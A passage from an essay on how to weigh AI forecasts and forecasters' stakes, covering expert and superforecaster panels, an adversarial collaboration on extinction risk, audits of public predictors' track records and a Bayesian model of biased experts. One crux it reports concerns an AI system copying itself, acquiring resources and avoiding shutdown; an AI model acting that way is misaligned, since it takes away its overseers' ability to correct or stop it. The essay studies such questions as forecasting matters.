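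The experts nevertheless disagreed a great deal. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. To measure disagreement across many questions, Murphy and colleagues used a standard formula:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' forecasts.

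Individual experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total uncertainty in the forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%. Murphy and colleagues don't say how much of that disagreement was between professions, but since the professions gave such similar forecasts, most of it was probably between people in the same line of work. Knowing that Clark works in industry and the professor at a university should therefore barely change a reader's guess about what each will predict.

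This doesn't show that stakes have no effect. People in one profession can have very different stakes, and the panel probably includes too few of those with the largest. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people the researchers originally set out to recruit but only 8% of those who responded. Giving their answers more weight made little difference to the results, but the missing staff might have answered differently. The leaders of these laboratories publicly forecast far faster progress than the panel did, and they have larger stakes and more inside information than almost anyone on it.

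Some participants discounted forecasts by people with a stake. One question was when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven of the most important problems in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one. Participants with high forecasts most often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving another. A participant with a low forecast pointed to AI's results on FrontierMath and dismissed "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

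The participant had good reason to be suspicious, but people at AI companies also knew about work that outsiders couldn't see. (Not everyone with a low forecast doubted AI's ability. Some were thinking of the rule that at least two years must pass after publication before anyone can receive the prize.)

The whole panel can also be wrong in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved just five. Still, the median expert had expected this progress to take five years, and it took a few weeks. As with Little's political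 scientists, taking a median can't correct an error that most people share.

Superforecasters and experts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of the forecasts about progress. Where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert thought that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. But the superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

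### Eight weeks of argument

The camps in the 2022 tournament exchanged arguments for four months, but neither materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Some readers blamed the format, suspecting that the superforecasters hadn't had time to absorb the case for worrying about AI, or that the experts seldom talked to thoughtful sceptics.

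Rosenberg and colleagues tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 11 risk-sceptical people, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 risk-concerned people, mostly through recommendations from the effective altruism movement and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

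The sceptics prepared by reading material on the dangers of AI that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on the subject. All the participants debated online. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

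At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25%. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

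Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two groups kept disagreeing, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. But the researchers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already been through one tournament designed to persuade them. People picked at random might have changed their views more.

Scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations in other fields report more changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. But these are self-reports, and a scholar can say that both sides changed their views a little without having to quantify the change.

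### What would change their minds

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them about events before 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years without one would make the concerned group less worried. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, only narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

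An example that they use to explain their measure shows how a crux works. Suppose a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast will rise to 29.7%. These figures have to average out to the present forecast:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The same rule limits how far sceptics can expect to move. If some piece of evidence would move a sceptic from 0.12% to 10%, they can give it at most a 1.2% chance of appearing, since 1.2% of 10% is already 0.12%. A consistent sceptic must therefore think it very unlikely that anything will soon make them seriously worried, and this expectation isn't a sign of stubbornness.

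The groups also differed on which questions would most change their minds. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, whereas the concerned group cared most about research on aligning AI. Evidence that settled one group's doubts would often not change the other group's view.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. This could reflect identity-protective cognition, since people who fear losing their place in a group have reason to change their views only when the group does. But Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence.

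Superforecasters on the later panel did change their views over nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 about how important AI will be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups shrank by more than half.

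By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on some questions. Their median date for an AI system that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The simplest explanation for the superforecasters' shift is that they saw what AI did during those nine months, but the panel's results can't show how much of the shift came from events and how much from other people's opinions.

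### Motives, priors and trust in long arguments

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress don't seem to explain most of the camps' disagreement about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert on the panel gives a 2% chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. That is a fivefold difference, whereas the concerned group's 20% was more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The two groups also gave almost the same chance, 88% and 90%, that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100.

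They disagreed much more about what would happen after that. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or widespread misery, the forecasts were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Many of the sceptics considered AI dangerous but expected the danger to arrive slowly.

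**Different priors** can explain this without any bias. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one appears, as many large mammals did after humans arrived. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% would need about five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as probable if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, to reach roughly 20%. Two months of discussion in 2023 could hardly have supplied that much.

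Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in the original tournament looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more when the risk of embarrassment was lower. As evidence, they report that people who were very worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Both findings are consistent with motivated reasoning, but also with differences in priors. Forecasters have less data about 2100 than about next year, so their priors matter more, as in Kay and colleagues' model of economists' forecasts. And people who mostly talk to others who share their worries will naturally overestimate how common those worries are.

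A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration argued that the concerned side has more reason to be biased, because AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster has little to lose by raising a risk estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The point about safety researchers is fair, but superforecasters have a stake too. Their reputation rests on a forecasting method that has worked well for questions about the next year or two, and they could find it uncomfortable to conclude that it fails on the most important question.

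Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters, also has a financial stake in whether AI models can forecast as well as superforecasters do. The Forecasting Research Institute has reported that several models now forecast about as well. Good Judgment disputes this in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the comparison relies on human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Readers can check that objection, so they needn't discount it because of who made it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in fact lists a new round of human forecasts among its plans for autumn 2026.

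The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. If an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 33% likely. Someone can accept all those figures and still think the conclusion is much less likely than that, because people who reason about unprecedented events often overlook something that isn't in any of the steps.

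This is a problem for the first view, that readers should check an argument and then ignore who made it. The participants spent weeks examining each other's arguments and understood them. But nobody can verify a premise about how an AI system far more capable than humans will behave, so each side still had to judge how much weight to give an unverified argument. A personal stake can affect that judgement as easily as it can affect a forecast.

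Another commenter on the summary suggested testing for bias by checking whether the concerned participants trust long arguments on many subjects or only on AI. Trusting them on many subjects might be mistaken but would be consistent, whereas trusting them only on AI would probably mean making an exception for an idea they are attached to. We could also test the sceptics by asking whether they demand real-world demonstrations before worrying about other unprecedented dangers. Rosenberg and colleagues list a similar question for future research. A third commenter argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory because there are no precedents, so the concerned group may use long arguments only because of the position they are defending.

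## The record of public AI predictions on both sides

The tournament forecasters answered questions that researchers had written. The best-known public predictors of AI choose their own claims, wording and deadlines, and they seldom give a probability. This makes their predictions harder to score, but they often explain their reasons at length, so we can compare those reasons, as well as their conclusions, with what happened.

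A prediction can fail because the forecaster reasoned sensibly but got the date or number wrong, or because the reasoning was bad. Either failure is a reason to trust the forecaster's dates and numbers less, but only bad reasoning is also a reason to trust their arguments less.

### Companies that were supposed to be dying

Dan Luu, a programmer who has audited several well-known forecasters, looked in 2026 at the writer Ed Zitron, the AI sceptic he had seen people cite most. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, starts with a talk from November 2024. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. This is what happened to the three companies' revenue:

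| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $165 billion | $201 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $350 billion | $403 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $262 billion | $305 billion | 18% |

Zitron's reasons were also poor, which matters because a defender could say that the companies just haven't died yet. For Meta, he cited an outside firm's estimate that Facebook's monthly users had fallen, but most other estimates were rising, as were Meta's own published usage figures. He blamed Google's troubles on an executive who had supposedly ruined its search engine. Even if that were true, Google could have grown through YouTube or its cloud business. Luu adds that changes that make search worse for users, such as disguising advertisements as results, tend to bring in more money. A reader could have found these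 flaws on the day of the talk, without waiting for the revenue figures.

Zitron also said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should be fired. Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. A reader pointed out to Luu that this prediction also conflicts with the talk, because a company forcing AI into all its products could have reached almost any number of users it liked. Zitron gave no probability, but his wording suggests near-certainty. If we read it as 99%, this miss has a Brier score of 0.98, about the same as the total for four predictions made at 50%.

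His claims that AI models had stopped improving are easier to check, because many were about the past. Both the claims and his argument for them were wrong. In December 2024 he said that generative AI products had been stuck for over a year, and in January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year before, though Luu notes that he admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026. He had argued that models would go on making things up about as often as they already did. Luu answers that programmers in 2024 could already reduce errors by having a model run its code, check what failed and try again.

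Luu quotes the blogger Michał Zalewski, who thinks that commentators get more attention for edgy opinions and gradually radicalise themselves, until an opinion becomes "an identity, a personal brand". AI enthusiasts can acquire this kind of identity stake in the same way.

### What AI supposedly couldn't do in mathematics

Other sceptics have been much more careful. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an August essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, divides AI's mathematical results into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and applications of known techniques to problems where no human expert had thought of using them. For example, AI used ideas from algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, and those with the right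 background had no particular reason to work on it.

The essay noted that none of these results had needed an extensive new theory, and concluded that AI was weak at building theories and "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

In September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. These results make "nowhere near" hard to defend, but they don't by themselves refute the argument about theories, because a clever combination of known techniques can solve a famous problem. Somebody has to read the proofs and decide whether they contain a new theory. That decision is easily biased, since almost any proof can be described as a recombination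 of earlier ideas. Readers who favor the distinction between new theories and recombinations should say what would count as a new theory before looking at the next proof.

The authors also expected AI to develop this kind of creativity eventually. They said they didn't know whether it would take months, years or decades, but guessed "sooner rather than later". That was an honest way to express uncertainty, but nobody can score such a guess, so the essay doesn't count for or against their record on dates.

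### Kurzweil's 86%

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has argued for decades that technological progress is accelerating. Articles about him often repeat the claim that 86% of his predictions came true, which counts 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". In 2022 Luu checked the list of predictions that one of these articles cited and put the figure at 7%.

An earlier assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil*, was more favorable, describing him as an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". It judged slightly more than 10% of his predictions impossible to decide. It also pointed out that these weren't yes-or-no questions, so being right even 30% of the time would be much better than chance. If a guesser would get a specific claim about technology right one time in twenty, 30% is impressive, while Luu's 7% would be barely better than guessing.

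Kurzweil's reasoning is easier to judge than his percentage. In 2001 he wrote that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years they would be growing by more than a year every year. People who lived long enough would then gain time faster than they used it up. But life expectancy was growing by only about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide growth came from reducing early deaths, which doesn't show that the longest lives can keep getting longer. By 2016 Kurzweil expected unbounded life expectancy in 2029, 18 years later than he had predicted in 2001.

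Anyone could have looked up the life expectancy figures in 2001, so this miss counts against the argument as well as the predicted date. Luu thinks Kurzweil, who expects endless acceleration, and Zitron, who expects progress to stop, reason in similar ways. Both cite numbers that look authoritative but don't support the conclusion, and when a prediction fails, they make a similar one with a later date.

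### Deadlines that have passed

Several leaders of AI companies have made predictions about dates near enough to check. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, marks only one of twelve predictions about 2025 fully correct. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the reviewer marked mostly false. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which the reviewer marked "false in the relevant sense".

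Musk's sentence contains no argument, so the failure of his prediction can count only against his judgement. He later said that superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and, if it didn't, would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Whether Amodei's prediction came true depends on what counts as code and whose code is counted. The reviewer reasonably refused to count lines, but someone who counted them at one company enthusiastic about AI might have reached a different verdict. Amodei's bigger prediction is still open. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying that AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027".

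Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, made the one correct prediction. He said that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the difficult tasks on an agreed list.

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospects for advanced AI, reached almost the opposite conclusion to the LessWrong review. He found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

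The reviews differ mainly because they cover different people. The LessWrong reviewer collected notable public predictions and acknowledged that people who make such predictions about the near future tend to expect impressive things. Todd relied mostly on surveys and panels, where cautious people answered the same questions as everyone else. He also had nine more months of results.

One event changed the picture a great deal. These are three forecasts of when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or something comparable:

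| Who | Forecast | How it looked at the end of 2025 | How it looked after September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidan McLau | 60% by the end of 2025 | Wrong | Nine months too early |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | Possible | 28 years too late |
| Todd | 7% by the end of 2027 | Reasonable | "Woefully off", as he says himself |

McLau's forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, better than Todd's 0.86, but on New Year's Day 2026 McLau would have looked like the worst forecaster of the three. Marcus's record also changed. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's success in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

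Todd has a stake in his conclusion, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. But he also reports his own misses. For example, he expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. He attributes such errors to expecting the faster progress since 2024 to fall partway back to the older trend, and to underestimating how quickly benchmark scores can rise after a slow start. Readers can therefore check whether his later forecasts repeat these mistakes.

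### Forecasters who mark their own work

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and the following edition grades them without changing the wording. By the report's own count, the 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025 include 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

Their accuracy is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if each counts as half and 67% if each counts in full. For the 2025 predictions alone, which included five partial hits, it ranges from 20% to 70%. They publish a reason for every grade and tell readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". They don't give probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.

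Most of their misses were about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Their reasoning seems to have been sound, but the one-year deadline was too short. Zitron's defenders also say that he was only early. We can test such a claim by asking whether the event later happened for the reasons the forecaster gave. The trade war did spread to chips, whereas Meta, Google and Microsoft have grown faster since Zitron's talk.

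In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has studied AI timelines for years, listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She checked them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models. AI had done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third. The other two were close or unclear. One of these was organising a child's birthday party. One model's answer was that AI had probably done this without anyone documenting it, but Cotra agreed with the other model's more doubtful answer. AI hadn't done four of the harder tasks, including planning a wedding for 100 guests.

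The fifth was to write a paper, from scratch, that could get into a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI had solved more than a dozen open problems by August, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She considered her forecast "beaten in spirit". If AI ends the year having done four of the five easier tasks and none of the other harder ones, Cotra's Brier score will be 0.10 if the paper doesn't count and 0.16, which is worse, if it does. Yet counting the paper would make her forecasts look perfectly calibrated, because AI would have done four of the five tasks she gave an 80% chance and one of the five she gave a 20% chance. Ten predictions are too few to make either measure reliable.

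She judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year, and she declined to raise that estimate automatically in response to the faster progress. She had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Her error on Pokémon may therefore be weak evidence about her error on research.

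### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the group checked the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Scores on fixing software were 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, and AI had sped up AI research less than predicted.

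To turn this into dates, the group stretched the scenario's timetable. The scenario came out in April 2025 and put the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, about 21 to 33 months later. Dividing those numbers by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. But 65% is an average across categories. Counting every prediction equally gives a median of 84%, which would put the rise between about May 2027 and July 2028. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they didn't think that topic deserved nearly half the weight. This choice made their scenario look less accurate, so an identity stake doesn't explain it well.

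They also reported an error in a graph published with the scenario. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace their model actually implied. Critics of the scenario could correctly cite the first figure, and defenders the second.

In November 2026 the assessment of one of these quantities reversed. After METR's investigation of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up research more than it had at the same point in the scenario, which put reality five months ahead. Their model had given this very little chance. They considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion. That should make a reader less confident in the February 2027 date they got by running the same model on the new figure. The model had predicted too little progress, but without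 knowing which part of it failed, nobody can say how the failure affects the new date.

### People who changed their minds

A forecaster's change of mind is stronger evidence when it goes against their own stake, because wishful thinking can't easily explain it. *AI 2027*'s forecasters had a reason to defend that year, but according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had expected slower progress, several of them moved towards its view during 2025. Some later moved back towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

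FutureSearch's forecasters had thought the scenario far-fetched, but a year later they too made a concession, writing that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had spent his career writing about the depth of human thought, made a larger concession after systems such as GPT-4 appeared, when he publicly gave up his belief that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away.

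Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had found the arguments for very fast AI progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. He had thought that larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, might produce a jump in ability. By August, AI might then have had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person eight hours. That month, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that companies had scaled up both training runs and reinforcement learning, and that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but that there had been no large jump. This counts against the claim that bigger training runs would lead to a sudden jump, as well as against the predicted date.

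In November 2026 Karthik Tadepalli withdrew support for a position he had endorsed weeks earlier. He had published an explanation of METR's report on Anthropic that largely agreed with its findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the report is evidence about automating AI research, but not about whether an AI that excels at research would soon surpass experts in everything else. People who expect slow progress usually doubt that second step, because data from other fields may be hard to collect. Readers can assess this argument without knowing Tadepalli's record.

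Many other people brought their predicted dates forward that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that they should have done so months earlier and worried that some were now overreacting. Most of them were responding to the same report, so their changes of mind are not independent evidence that it was right.

Some forecasters have put money on their views. In 2025, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, at a cost of at most $100,000 per paper. Besiroglu gets three-to-one odds, so the bet is worth taking for him if he thinks the chance is above 25%, and for Litt if he thinks it is lower. The bet therefore reveals less about their views than stated probabilities would, but they had to agree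 in advance on what would count as success.

Another bet, for $1,000, depends on whether Litt says at the end of 2030 that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research. As a mathematician, Litt has an identity stake in the answer, although after 2026 it would be hard for him to say no. Neither bet has reached its deadline, so no mathematician has lost money on either yet.

### How an audit can mislead

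The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes failures going back to the 1950s, such as Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. It lists predictions only as falsified or still open, so even a good forecaster will have a hit rate of zero there. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does record hits, but it selects the "loudest" predictions. By August it had settled five, with one hit. People seldom promote cautious forecasts loudly, so this record is better evidence about loud predictions than about people who expect fast progress.

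Auditors can also be unfair by including the wrong kind of prediction. Before Luu's audit, a user of a pro-AI forum had compiled a list of Zitron's failures, including a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. But Luu didn't count this as a success either, because OpenAI already expected to lose money, which left it few other options. Forecasters can improve their hit rate by adding predictions that are almost certain to come true. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's 2022 audit, mainly by betting against people who had made rash claims. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, but Luu admires his record because Yegge understood where the industry was going and often missed only on details.

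Hit rates also depend on when they are calculated. Suppose one person predicts every January that AI will surpass humans that year, and another predicts that it won't. If it happens in the tenth year, the first person will have been right once and the second nine times. Until then, the second person's record will be perfect, though neither has any idea when it will happen. Predicting that AI will never surpass humans is even safer, because although no date can prove the prediction right, it can't be refuted until AI does surpass them.

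Several failed predictions may come from a single mistake. Zitron's predictions about Meta, Google and Microsoft all failed in the same boom, so they aren't evidence of three separate errors of judgement. The failures still show that his premise was wrong, because a decline could have appeared at any of the three companies and didn't. Similarly, Kurzweil's many misses are weaker evidence about his general ability than about the assumption behind them, that progress in almost every field accelerates.

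Auditors have stakes too. Luu says that he owns AI companies only through ordinary index funds, apart from some early investments with little in AI, and that he has criticised people on both sides. But he has a reputation for careful checking, and he plainly dislikes Zitron's work. He chose predictions by asking ChatGPT for a list, then read the posts it pointed to and removed unfalsifiable claims. He expects his audit to contain errors, and corrected one after a reader noticed that Zitron had probably been writing about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. Several people responded to the audit by falsely claiming that he worked for the chip-maker Nvidia.

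A larger audit can avoid some of these problems. Open Philanthropy describes how Richard Albright assessed 100 technology forecasts from a 1960s book about the year 2000. He asked eight experts to judge all 100 independently on a five-point scale. Nobody selected only the embarrassing forecasts, and readers can see how far the judges agreed. The audit would be better still if the judges graded the reasoning before they knew the outcome, since an argument seems worse once we know its conclusion was wrong.

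### What a bad record should change

Readers who discover that someone reasons badly should put less trust in the parts of that person's work they haven't checked. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Luu quotes, examined a spreadsheet that Zitron had used to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue. It left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two autumn months as one. Few readers would have looked for such mistakes. Those who learn of them should be more doubtful about Zitron's next calculation, but only until they have checked it.

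Suppose an argument needs five premises, and earlier checks suggest that 30% of the writer's factual claims are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five premises are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For a writer who gets 2% of claims wrong, it is about 90%. If the reader verifies four of the premises, the chances rise to 70% and 98%. If the reader verifies all five, the writer's record is no longer needed to judge the premises, but the reader still has to ask what the writer left out.

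Forecasts from people who have reasoned sensibly but got the dates wrong need a different correction. The State of AI Report's predictions about chips and export controls are a reason to add a few years to its next deadline, but not to distrust its account of how trade wars spread. Likewise, someone who accepts Todd's finding about company leaders can stretch a leader's next six-month forecast to between six and 18 months, but the finding is no reason to reject a benchmark score the leader cites in support of that forecast.

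Good records need the same care. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argued that self-improving AI would not suddenly take off. The blog that published the piece introduced him as a futurist who had foreseen the rise of solar power and batteries. That is a good reason to read him and perhaps to give his unexplained hunches about technology some extra weight. But solar panels don't design better solar panels, so predicting their rise didn't test his judgment on the point in dispute, which is whether AI can design better AI.

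## A worked case: two interested experts, one question

Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will find a way to halve the computing power needed to train a leading language model, given a one-sentence goal and no further help. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then hears from two experts. One is an engineer at an AI laboratory, whose shares will be worth more if people expect the answer to be yes. The other is a professor who does this kind of research and would like the answer to be no.

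This example shows what a reader has to estimate and which estimates affect the result most. The question, the experts and their probabilities are imaginary, so the results aren't evidence about 2028.

### An expert's bare word

An expert who has no stake and gives no reasons says yes with probability 0.8 if the true answer is yes, and 0.2 if it is no. Their yes has a likelihood ratio of 4, so a reader who thought yes was 20% likely (odds of 1 to 4) moves to 50% (even odds).

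The engineer knows just as much, but half the time the stake alone would make them say yes. The rest of the time they judge as well as the expert with no stake. So they say yes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the answer is yes, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is no. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the reader's probability that the answer is yes to only 27%.

The general formula is

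likelihood ratio = (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *h*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*),

where *s* is the probability that the stake alone would produce a yes, and *h* and *f* are the probabilities that the expert would otherwise say yes when the answer is yes and when it is no. If *s* is 0, the expert's word keeps its full value, and if *s* is 1, it is worthless.

Expertise can't make up for a large *s*. Even if the engineer's own judgement were perfect (*h* = 1 and *f* = 0), the ratio would be only 1/0.5 = 2, and the reader would reach only 33%.

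### Speaking against a stake

Now suppose the professor says yes. Their stake is as strong as the engineer's, but it would make them say no half the time. So they say yes with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the answer is yes, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it is no. The ratio is 4, the same as for an expert with no stake, because the professor's bias makes a yes rarer but can't cause one.

A statement against interest therefore deserves the same weight as a neutral expert's word. Being surprising doesn't earn it extra weight, because the surprise comes from how seldom the professor says yes, and that is equally true whether or not yes is correct.

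If the two experts make up their minds independently, the reader can multiply their ratios:

| Engineer | Professor | Reader ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |
| No | No | 4% |
| No | Yes | 20% |

When each expert gives the answer their stake favours, the two answers cancel out, as in the earlier example of equal and opposite stakes. When both say yes, most of the change in the reader's estimate comes from the professor's answer, which would have brought the estimate to 50% on its own.

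All of this depends on knowing which answer each expert's stake favors. If the professor wanted a grant to study AI, a ratio of 4 could be far too high.

### Bayesian models of personal attacks

An *ad hominem* argument attacks the speaker instead of the claim, and textbooks usually call it a fallacy. Some psychologists treat it as information about the speaker's reliability and calculate how far it should lower a listener's belief in the claim. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, use the same values, 0.8 and 0.2, for a reliable speaker. But their unreliable speaker is equally likely to affirm or deny a claim whether or not it is true.

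If the engineer answered by coin toss half the time, their yes would have a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and would raise the reader's probability to 32%. Their no would lose as much value. A one-way stake weakens the engineer's yes more but doesn't weaken their no.

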